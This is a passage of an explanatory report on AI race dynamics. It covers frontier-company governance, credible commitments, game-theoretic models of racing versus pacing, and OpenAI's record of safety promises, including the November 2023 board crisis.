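# Can AI company leaders and national governments be relied on to restrain the AI race?

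## What racing is, and what it means to rely on a leader

The AI race is the competition among a few companies, and between the United States and China, to build the most capable artificial intelligence first. The main American competitors are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. They are called frontier AI companies because they train systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. A few people decide how fast they go. A chief executive can start a training run, delay a release or stop work for a month, and a head of government can press the companies to go faster or slow them down. The fear is that competitors afraid of losing will skimp on safety until one of them releases or loses control of a system that does enormous harm.

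Many of the people racing share that fear. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company knew how to align its systems (make them pursue the intended aims) and monitor them (notice when they don't) well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He published this three days after OpenAI released its most capable model (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). That month Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down. In November he rang the Nasdaq's opening bell for a share sale that raised $81.3 billion (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026). On 30 November Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, signed an essay which concluded that the company would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future (Free Press Journal, *ChatGPT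 Turns 4*, 2026). The next day he told an Amazon conference that he expected progress to accelerate again in 2027 (Business Standard, *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'*, 2026).

A leader who thinks a dangerous technology is coming anyway may sincerely prefer to be among the people building it. But a hypocrite would say the same thing, and Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, suspects hypocrisy. In a post quoted by Axios, he said that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. The leaders' speeches alone can't show whether they are sincere, but what they did afterwards might.

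### Racing and pacing, with two companies

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, are each about to train a new model. Each could finish in six months with hurried safety tests or in twelve with thorough ones. If it had no rival, each would take twelve months.

Racing means developing AI faster, or with less safety work, than a company would choose to if no rival might get ahead. If Alder takes six months because it fears Birch will, Alder is racing. A company that sees no danger and would have taken six months anyway may be reckless, but it isn't racing in this sense, and a truce with its rivals wouldn't slow it much. Pacing means deliberately slowing capabilities development, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Alder and Birch are pacing if both take the twelve months while they continue training and selling.

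Unilateral restraint is slowing down without any assurance that rivals will do the same. If Alder takes twelve months and Birch takes six, Alder loses customers and the world still gets a hurried model. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would be better off cooperating. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, prefers a looser definition from earlier work by Amanda Askell and colleagues, who called the race to the bottom a collective action problem in which each party *believes* that defecting is in its interest. The looser definition is safer because a catastrophe would hit Alder too, so Alder may be wrong about what it gains by rushing. Formal models of races can help show when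 it is wrong.

A conditional commitment is a promise to slow down only if others do, or only if a stated danger appears. Alder might promise to take twelve months if Birch does too, or to stop if its tests show that the model can help build a weapon. Anthropic's position in late 2026 is of the first kind, at least as Mowshowitz (2026) reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close commentary on the company's stock-market filing. On this reading, Anthropic will slow down only if the industry does, though it will let outside experts work inside the company to check its safety practices whatever its rivals do.

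Conditional promises avoid the worst of unilateral restraint, but they introduce the problem of verification. Birch can't see what Alder is doing in its data centres, so if Alder promises to take twelve months and quietly takes six, Birch only finds out when the product is on sale.

### Does it matter who is in charge?

People who follow the race tend towards one of two views about its leaders.

On the dispositional view, a good deal depends on who the leaders are. A leader's disposition is their lasting beliefs, aims and habits, such as how much danger they see and how much they mind losing. The argument is strongest for decisions that no rule or market settles. If a test gives an ambiguous warning the week before a launch, for example, two executives with the same rivals and investors could easily make different choices. Proponents call leaders stabilising if their presence makes mutual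 restraint more likely, and unreliable if their promises of restraint are poor guides to what they later do, whatever the motive. Anthropic has built this view into its corporate constitution. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the company's filing describes its seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and gives them 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

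On the structural view, competition, investors and rival states would push any leader in the same direction. Axios estimated that about 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in September that the country can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". There is also a selection effect. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned that month rather than contribute to what he saw as a reckless race between his employer and OpenAI. When the most worried people leave, those who remain are a little less worried on average, and the same presumably happens among executives.

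Even company leaders who wanted to slow down might hesitate to tell each other. Felstead points out that a regulator could see an agreement among competitors to pause development as a cartel restricting output, and that the mere possibility of an antitrust case may deter companies.

The structural argument relies partly on pressure from investors, but ordinary shareholders can't vote out the leaders of several of these companies. The pressure there has to come in other ways, chiefly through bills the company has already agreed to pay. Anthropic had committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Only $69.8 billion of that falls due within twelve months, and Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the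 end of September, before the share sale. It could afford one slow year but hardly several, because the remaining $825 billion or so makes sense only for a company that keeps growing very fast. Amodei therefore has real freedom to choose in the short run, but by making these commitments he gave up some of the freedom he would have had later.

That seems a better way to frame the disagreement than asking which view is true. Leaders have some freedom to act, though how much varies between companies and over time, and the useful evidence is about how they used it.

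### What makes a promise believable

If Birch is to rely on Alder's word and slow down, Alder needs to make a credible commitment, which is a promise others can expect it to keep because Alder would lose by breaking it or because someone can enforce it. The theory of credible commitment comes from the study of war and bargaining.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party to a bargain can gain by giving up some of its own options. A general who burns the bridge behind his army can't retreat, so the enemy believes that he will fight. To be believed, a promise also needs some limit on the freedom to break it. Schelling noted that textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. The right is valuable because nobody would lend money to a firm that couldn't be sued.

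Anthropic's founders limited their own control when they gave a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to elect most of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. The weak point is that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together, as Mowshowitz notes.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways leaders can show that they are serious. They tie their hands when they arrange to suffer a penalty later if they go back on their word. They sink costs when they give up something now that they can't recover whatever they do next, as when a government mobilises troops. A sunk cost is evidence that a leader cares, since one who didn't care wouldn't have incurred it, but it gives the leader no reason to keep their word later. Tied hands do give such a reason, and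 in Fearon's model leaders did better on average by tying them, although this also raised the risk of war.

In October 2025, OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were in a position to object, so OpenAI signed terms to satisfy them. Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), OpenAI's nonprofit parent keeps the sole power to appoint the company's directors. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that, under the Delaware terms, the directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests at all on safety and security questions. These terms are an example of hand-tying, because OpenAI faces consequences only if it breaks them, and state officials are in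 a position to notice. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), from a campaign that opposed OpenAI's original plan, counts twenty such concessions and ranks the rule about stockholders' interests as the most important.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 and later said this had "a real competitive cost". If the pause did set OpenAI back against its rivals, it is evidence that the company's leaders care about something besides winning. But OpenAI made the claim in an essay arguing for shared standards that would also bind its rivals, so it had some reason to make the setback sound large.

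Fearon's best-known idea, from *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), is that leaders suffer "audience costs" at home when they take a public stand and then back down. Amodei exposed himself to something like these costs on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. He declared that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it takes to be confident in their safety, and that the company would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

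A president who backs down faces one electorate, whereas Amodei faces employees who might resign if he broke that promise and shareholders who might sell if he kept it. The statement also names no threshold, so Anthropic will decide for itself when it has become confident enough. This fits a criticism of Fearon in Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard's *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), which examined past crises and found that leaders rarely say anything clear enough to trap themselves.

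### Who can overrule the leaders

Enforcement from inside a company depends on who can remove the person at the top, and the head of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, changed in 2026. In August, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis handed over its daily operations and became its chair and the chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet (ETV Bharat, *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist*, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu now oversees the development of Gemini, Google's main family of models, and reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Bonk, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*, 2026). Anyone relying on Hassabis's caution should therefore take into account that he now works on long-term strategy and no longer runs the laboratory.

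| Company | Leader, December 2026 | Who can remove or overrule the leader |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive | The company's board. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints its members and can replace them, and the foundation's safety committee can halt a release |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive | The board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of its seven directors; the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on the others |
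| Google DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu runs operations; Demis Hassabis is chair | Sundar Pichai, and above him Alphabet's board |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Elon Musk, chief executive and chairman of SpaceX | Nobody, without Musk's own votes |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive and chairman | In practice nobody, since he controls most of the votes |

The arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic may prove weaker in a crisis than they look in a table. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Altman sits on the foundation's board, so he helps choose his own overseers. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that Anthropic's trust can't dismiss Amodei itself and would have to act through the directors it elects. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amodei is one of seven founders with an equal say over their block of votes, so the others could outvote him there.

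Musk is the extreme case. He held 83.8% of SpaceX's votes shortly before the company listed its shares in June, and The Standard's *SpaceX IPO gives Musk sweeping power and curbs shareholder rights* concluded that nobody but Musk can fire him. Yet Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* quotes him as saying in 2025 that he wanted enough control of Tesla, his car company, to steer it but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy".

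Control of this kind protects a cautious leader from impatient shareholders, but it also leaves nobody to correct a reckless one, so more depends on the leader's disposition.

### Four tests for a promise

The same four questions apply to every company and government in the following chapters. They can be answered without knowing whether the leader meant what he said.

1. Was the promise specific? OpenAI's charter, which Felstead quotes, commits the company to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to start assisting it. The action is admirably clear. But OpenAI judges for itself which rivals are value-aligned, so it could decline to help any of them without plainly breaking its word.

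2. Did keeping it cost anything? A company that delays a product it wasn't ready to sell has shown very little. Lost revenue, lost staff or a lost lead shows more, particularly when someone other than the company has measured the loss.

3. Did the leader keep it when a rival pulled ahead? Restraint is cheapest for whoever is in front. If no rival has yet advanced, the promise is untested, which is different from broken and also different from kept.

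4. Could an outsider check or enforce it? Often even the competitors can't. OpenAI said in its November essay that it regularly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all belong, announced an agreement to share safety information in March 2025, and Felstead could find very few public details of how it works.

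## When slowing down serves a company's own interest

A company's promise to slow down needs little enforcement if slowing down is in its interest anyway. Economists and philosophers have built simple mathematical models of technology races to find out when it is. These models are useful because they separate the features of a race that no executive can change from those that depend on what the executive believes and wants. They are too crude to predict what OpenAI or Anthropic will do next year.

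### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagined several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a level of capability set by chance, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that things go well, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

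A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the payoff is 1 minus the team's "enmity", which measures how much it minds a rival succeeding. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who builds the AI, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Capability can fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, m, and a high m means skill matters more than risk-taking. If a team cuts its safety level, s, by a tiny amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/m. Winning is worth se more than losing, where e is the enmity between teams, so the expected gain is xse/m. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by x if the team wins. Each of n equal teams has a 1/n chance of winning, so the expected loss is x/n. The gain and loss balance when s = m/(en), and teams take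 full precautions if m/(en) is 1 or more.

With m = 1 and two teams whose enmity (how much they mind losing) is 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams take full precautions and the risk disappears. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the risk is 80%. The formula multiplies enmity by the number of teams, so halving enmity reduces the risk as much as halving the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing both by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

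Adding teams lowers the risk, however, when skill matters a lot and each team knows its own capability but nobody else's. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

Oddly, giving teams more information can raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and m = 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety just enough to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing can't adjust its risks this way. When enmity and m are both low, knowing both capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own (with both values at 0.5, the risks are 67% and 78%), but knowing neither is still safest, at 50%.

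Each team in this model chooses once, so it can't slow down, see what its rival does, and speed up again if the rival takes advantage. Real companies can, and this changes the results a good deal.

### Racing and pacing over time

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked when profit-maximising companies would slow down without any government making them. They published the paper in September, the same month Amodei called on the industry to pace itself. Alder and Birch from the previous chapter can stand in for the two companies in their model.

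Each of the two companies chooses a development speed, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed), and can change it at any moment. A company's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the frontier is the higher of the two capabilities.

There is also a safety threshold, which is roughly the level of capability that alignment research and public institutions can cope with. It rises at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. A company at full speed therefore advances faster than the threshold, and one that develops at speed g keeps pace with it.

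The hazard rate is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. It is zero until the frontier passes the safety threshold, then positive, and it may grow as the frontier moves further above the threshold. If a company pauses when its model is already above the threshold, the model stays dangerous until safety catches up.

In the model, a company's profits grow with its own capability at rate a and shrink with its rival's at rate b, where a is larger than b. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Each company adds up its expected future profits, discounting later ones at rate r.

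Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both companies go at full speed whatever happens. In the pacing profile, companies that are level advance to the safety threshold and then move along it together at speed g. If one company is ahead, the other races to catch up while the leader picks the most profitable moment to stop and wait.

A pattern is an equilibrium if neither company can gain by departing from it alone. The main theorem covers strategies that depend only on the companies' current positions and on where safety stands. It uses an "effective hazard", which boils a changing hazard down to the constant one that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable. The results fall into three regions:

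- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(a − b), racing is an equilibrium, and in no equilibrium do two companies level with safety pace forever.
- If it lies between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, including those two values, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)a, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't.

The cut-offs reflect how much profit growth a company loses by slowing down. Slowing from full speed to g loses it (1 − g)a. If its rival slows too, the company regains (1 − g)b, because the rival does it less damage. A company therefore loses less when both slow than when it slows alone. In the middle region, the danger is great enough to justify the smaller loss but not the larger one.

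### A worked example

Let the hazard above the threshold be a constant, h. Take the invented values r = 0.25, a = 0.5, b = 0.3 and g = 0.5, with time in years.

If Alder and Birch both race from the threshold, their profits grow at a − b = 0.2 a year and each company is worth 1/(r − a + b + h) times its current yearly profit. If both pace, their profits grow half as fast but there is no risk, and each is worth 1/(r − g(a − b)), or 6.7 times its yearly profit. Racing therefore makes each company worth more when h is below (1 − g)(a − b), or 0.10.

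| Hazard, h | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibria under the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 14.3 | 6.7 | Racing |
| 0.15 | 5.0 | 6.7 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.30 | 2.9 | 6.7 | Pacing |

The two middle columns compare what the companies get if they behave alike. A company might still do better by changing its behaviour alone, so the columns don't show that either outcome is an equilibrium. Showing that requires the theorem, whose upper cut-off here is (1 − g)a = 0.25.

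The middle row is troubling because at h = 0.15, or about a 14% chance of disaster a year, both companies are better off if they both pace, but if Alder expects Birch to race regardless, Alder's best reply is to race too. The loss from slowing alone can be small. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, one company has a slight lead over a rival that never slows. The leader earns 0.3448 per unit of its starting profit if it keeps racing and 0.3396 if it first lets the rival catch up, a difference of 1.5%.

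Companies can sustain the better outcome, in which both pace, by threatening to race. Each company paces as long as both always have, and if either speeds up, both race forever. The threat is believable because a company's best response to a rival that races is to race too. At h = 0.02 no such threat works, because both companies want to race anyway.

A leader who puts off slowing down until the danger is obvious may find that doing so no longer serves the company's interest. If the two companies are level but already above the threshold, they must pause and bear the risk until safety catches up. With h = 0.15, waiting is worthwhile only if it would take less than about 1.3 years. If it would take longer, they prefer to race on, even though they would have chosen to pace had they started at the threshold.

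### How a leader's disposition can alter a race

These results can change depending on how dangerous a leader thinks the technology is, how patient they are, how much they care about harm to outsiders, how much they would hate a rival to win, and what they expect the rival to do.

Perceived hazard probably matters most. No one knows the true hazard, h, so each leader acts on a guess. If Alder's chief executive believes h is 0.02, Alder can expect at least 14.3 from racing from a level start, whatever Birch does, which is more than any offer to pace together would give it. One complacent leader is therefore enough to prevent a mutual slowdown. But if the leader of the company in front believes h is above 0.25, that company can expect to do better by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that never will.

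Patience doesn't always favour slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh find that greater patience (a lower discount rate) favours pacing if the hazard grows as the frontier moves further ahead of safety, because a patient leader gives more weight to the worse dangers later in the race. If the hazard is constant, patience doesn't affect which equilibria exist.

Concern for losses to society could give companies a much stronger reason to slow down. The companies in the model lose only their own profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies also cared about other people's losses. In the worked example, suppose Alder's leader treats the harm to outsiders as a cost equal to K times the company's current yearly profit. Even at h = 0.02, joint pacing beats joint racing once K is above about 103. For a company with a yearly profit of $10 billion,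 that is roughly $1 trillion, and a catastrophe that ended the whole industry would surely cost the world more. A leader who counted even a fraction of outsiders' losses might therefore choose differently from one who counted only profits.

In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, enmity makes everyone less safe. The closest equivalent in the later model is b, the damage a rival's progress does to profits, but a larger b has the opposite effect. It lowers the first cut-off, because companies that do each other a lot of harm gain more from a truce. The two results are compatible. A leader who dislikes losing money to a rival has a reason to make peace, but mutual restraint won't appeal much to one who would rather risk a disaster than watch a particular person win.

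The fifth is each company's beliefs about its rival. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (July 2026), models two companies that each want to stop if the other does. In this version, stopping is permanent, and each company learns that the other has stopped only after a delay. Each also suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both companies are willing to stop, because each suspects that the other is not. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. If trust is high, two companies that are both willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever.

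A leader's reputation therefore matters, at least when the danger is moderate. A leader's wish for restraint makes it safer for a rival to slow down only if the rival knows about it.

### When it helps to see what a rival is doing

More information raises the risk in the 2013 model, while *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* finds that secrecy raises it. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the information arrives at different times and has different uses.

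In the older model, teams learn how strong everyone is before making their only choice. This helps them decide how much safety to give up, but they can't then punish a rival who gave up too much. In the newer model, each company watches the other continuously and can respond. Alder hesitates to break away because Birch would see it and start racing too.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a company's newest models stay hidden until it releases them, after a fixed lag. During the lag, a company can race in secret and build a lead that its rival can't immediately undo. If the hazard is between the two cut-offs, pacing is sustainable only if the lag is short enough. In the worked example, the longest tolerable lag is about 2.4 years with h = 0.15, but only a little over five months with h = 0.11, just above the lower cut-off. A truce between companies that see only a modest danger therefore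 needs much closer monitoring. Pacing is sustainable at any lag if the hazard is above the upper cut-off, but if it is below the lower one, pacing is unsustainable however open the companies are.

This is the economic case for embedded evaluators, outside experts with nearly the same access as employees. Fudenberg and Koh mention METR, a group that tests frontier models, as the sort of organisation that could report on companies' internal progress before anything goes on sale.

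Openness has a drawback, though, when stopping is permanent. In *Racing to Ruin*, each company would prefer to stop second, because the first to stop falls behind until its rival notices and follows. With faster detection, a company loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat better monitoring can therefore destroy the equilibrium in which both stop early, while much better monitoring restores it. But when detection is very slow, Fudenberg and Koh find that the race can continue forever even if neither company doubts the other's rationality.

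An evaluator could confirm that a company is keeping to an agreed pace without publishing how close the company is to its rivals. This might avoid some of the danger in the 2013 model, but none of the models includes such an arrangement.

### What one company's restraint achieves

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates whether, if one of three AI companies slows down, the other two will follow. Each company chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable, during the period when AI advances from automating the work of machine-learning engineers to surpassing the best human scientists in every field.

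When the three companies each set their own spending, they each spend 50% on capability research. The period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under the common rule that would maximise their joint payoff, research falls to 0.06%, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%.

When one company adopts the 0.06% share alone, its two rivals slow only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one the common rule achieves. A gentler cut, to 10%, leaves the rivals at 46% and the risk at 68%, whereas the risk would be 52% if all three companies made that cut. If these figures are right, a leader who adopted the 0.06% share could lower the chance of a global catastrophe by 18 percentage points without anybody's agreement, but would almost certainly lose the race.

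The assumptions determine even whether rivals slow down or speed up when one company shows restraint. Gan shows that after a small act of restraint, rivals slow down if the prize for winning is large compared with what every survivor keeps, and speed up if it is small. Gan's main example is exactly on the boundary between these two cases.

The companies race because each ignores what its rivals would lose in a catastrophe it caused, and because each hopes to win the commercial prize by arriving early. To measure the effect of competing for the prize, Gan awarded it by lottery, so that speed no longer affected who won. Research fell to 0.33% and the chance of catastrophe to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule.

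That figure depends on which force is removed first. If the companies first learn to count their rivals' losses, removing the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap, and the average over the two orders is 65%. That average falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% rather than 75%. Gan set the strength of the contest at whatever level would make companies spend 50% on research, rather than measuring it, and took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It is safer to conclude that the wish to be first causes a large part of the damage and multiplies the effect of disregarding rivals' losses. Research falls to 0.33% without the contest and to 3.1% without that disregard, so neither force alone produces anything close to 50%.

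Safety work may therefore reduce risk less than hoped if nothing limits speed. When Gan raised the share of computing power that every company devoted to safety research from 5% to 25%, the companies used some of the extra safety to race harder, and the risk fell only to 54%. The paper likewise predicts that the White House accord of September 2026 will not slow the race, since it does not address speed.

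### What the models leave out

All these results assume that a company can lower its own risk by slowing down, or by getting its rival to slow down. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, drops that assumption and concludes that making a catastrophe worse doesn't deter anyone from racing. In this model, the winner takes nearly everything, and a rival that is already accelerating will deploy its system whatever anyone else does. A catastrophe would then hurt a company that waited as much as one that went ahead, so its severity doesn't affect which choice is better for the company.

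Tan contrasts this with earlier work by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable once the expected harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan says the results differ because their players choose before the race begins, while his are already racing. The main question is whether a rival would respond to restraint. Tan's assumptions fit the companies of 2026 rather badly, since several earn large revenues at once and coming second is still worth a lot. They may fit two governments better, if each believes that the other would use a decisive lead to dominate it.

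The models also oversimplify safety. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the companies do, so neither can raise it faster by hiring more safety researchers. Both companies also know exactly where it is. Real companies disagree about how dangerous their systems are, and one with a financial interest in continuing may find a lower estimate of the danger easier to believe.

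Each company in the models is also a single decision-maker, with no board, no employees who might leave and no bills to pay. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, developing a better AI model costs nothing, whereas computing contracts like Anthropic's make each year of slower growth more costly. That added cost corresponds to a larger value of *a* in the paper's model, so the danger must be greater before pacing benefits a company.

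Finally, these models don't include communication between companies. Companies judge each other by their actions, so a public promise matters only if it changes what a rival expects. It might do so in the middle region, where each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and a believable promise could move both from racing to pacing. If the leaders think the danger is low, the same promise would have very little effect, because either company would gain by breaking it.

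## OpenAI and Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its founders, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, didn't want to leave advanced AI to profit-seeking companies such as Google. OpenAI has since made more promises of restraint than most of its rivals, and has revised or dropped several.

### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to assist a safety-conscious rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

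OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause. It applies only if OpenAI concedes that a rival will probably build AGI first, and OpenAI would have to estimate the rival's chances from outside. As long as OpenAI thinks it is ahead, it can keep racing however dangerous the race becomes. Even a sincere attempt to invoke the clause might run into the antitrust problem that Felstead describes, since one large competitor would be agreeing with another to leave the market.

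In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as a safeguard, alongside a cap on shareholders' returns meant to keep the company from being tempted to deploy something catastrophic for unlimited profit. By April 2026, the clause was no longer in the company's account of itself. Altman (2026) instead wrote in *Our principles* that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further".

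Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That goes slightly too far, because OpenAI kept the Charter, which contains the promise to do so, on its website, and Altman didn't withdraw it. But his new principles leave out the promise, and he didn't explain why, even though he promised in the same document to be transparent about when and why the company's principles change. The promise's status is therefore unclear, and a rival could hardly plan around it.

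### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They said in a statement that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day. By Monday Microsoft, the largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who followed them, and more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, on which D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep his seat.

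The directors' reasons came out slowly. In a 2024 podcast, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), gives two examples. Altman told the directors that an internal safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one. He also told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers had said a later model didn't need the safety board's review. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who had not said that.

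Sutskever testified in October 2025, in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn towards profit, which went to trial in 2026. He said he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another, and that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. But he conceded that much of the memo relied on material from Murati, and that he hadn't checked some of its claims with the people they concerned.

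Altman's defenders rely mostly on an inquiry that the new board commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale. According to OpenAI's summary, the inquiry found that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and didn't arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, two of the new directors, said they had found him highly forthcoming. OpenAI never published the full findings, so outsiders can't weigh them against Hagey's examples. The two accounts don't flatly contradict each other, since directors who can't trust what a chief executive tells them about safety reviews have a safety problem even if they never objected to a particular product.

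Sutskever also testified that during the weekend the directors discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. He opposed the idea, and it soon collapsed. Toner has disputed his description of her part in it. As far as is publicly known, this is the closest OpenAI has come to joining forces with a safety-minded rival, though the directors were looking for a way out of a crisis and weren't applying the Charter.

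The board had the legal power to remove Altman, but it lacked the support of employees, who could quit, and of Microsoft, which could hire them. Toner and McCauley later argued in *The Economist* that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit. A narrower reading is that the four directors who removed Altman explained almost nothing, and so gave employees no reason to side with them. On either reading, OpenAI's directors, including those on the board in 2026, have to expect that overruling Altman will fail unless the staff accept it.

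### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI dedicated 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem, spread over four years.

The words "to date" made this promise smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI's total computing power later grew tenfold, the pledged fifth would be only 2% of the new total. Yet the company seems to have broken even this smaller promise. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. A few days after Leike's statement, *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen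 sources, that OpenAI had never given the team its 20% and had repeatedly refused its requests. The company dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

Outsiders learned about this only because people left and talked, which OpenAI's contracts had discouraged. That same month, the news site Vox revealed that departing employees could lose their vested shares if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Altman apologised, said he hadn't known and dropped the terms. Vox then published company documents he had signed that allowed such forfeitures. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but for years the people best placed to report a broken safety promise risked losing a great deal of money if they did.

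John Schulman, another co-founder, also left in August 2024 to focus on alignment at Anthropic, and Murati left in September. Miles Brundage, who had advised the company on its readiness for AGI, left in October, and OpenAI disbanded his team. Some had ordinary reasons for leaving, but OpenAI was left with fewer people who had both the standing to tell Altman to slow down and a record of caring about it.

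### Restructuring and the end of the profit cap

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a structure that would have taken control of the business away from its nonprofit parent. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed a revised restructuring that October. The nonprofit kept its powers over the company's directors and releases, described earlier.

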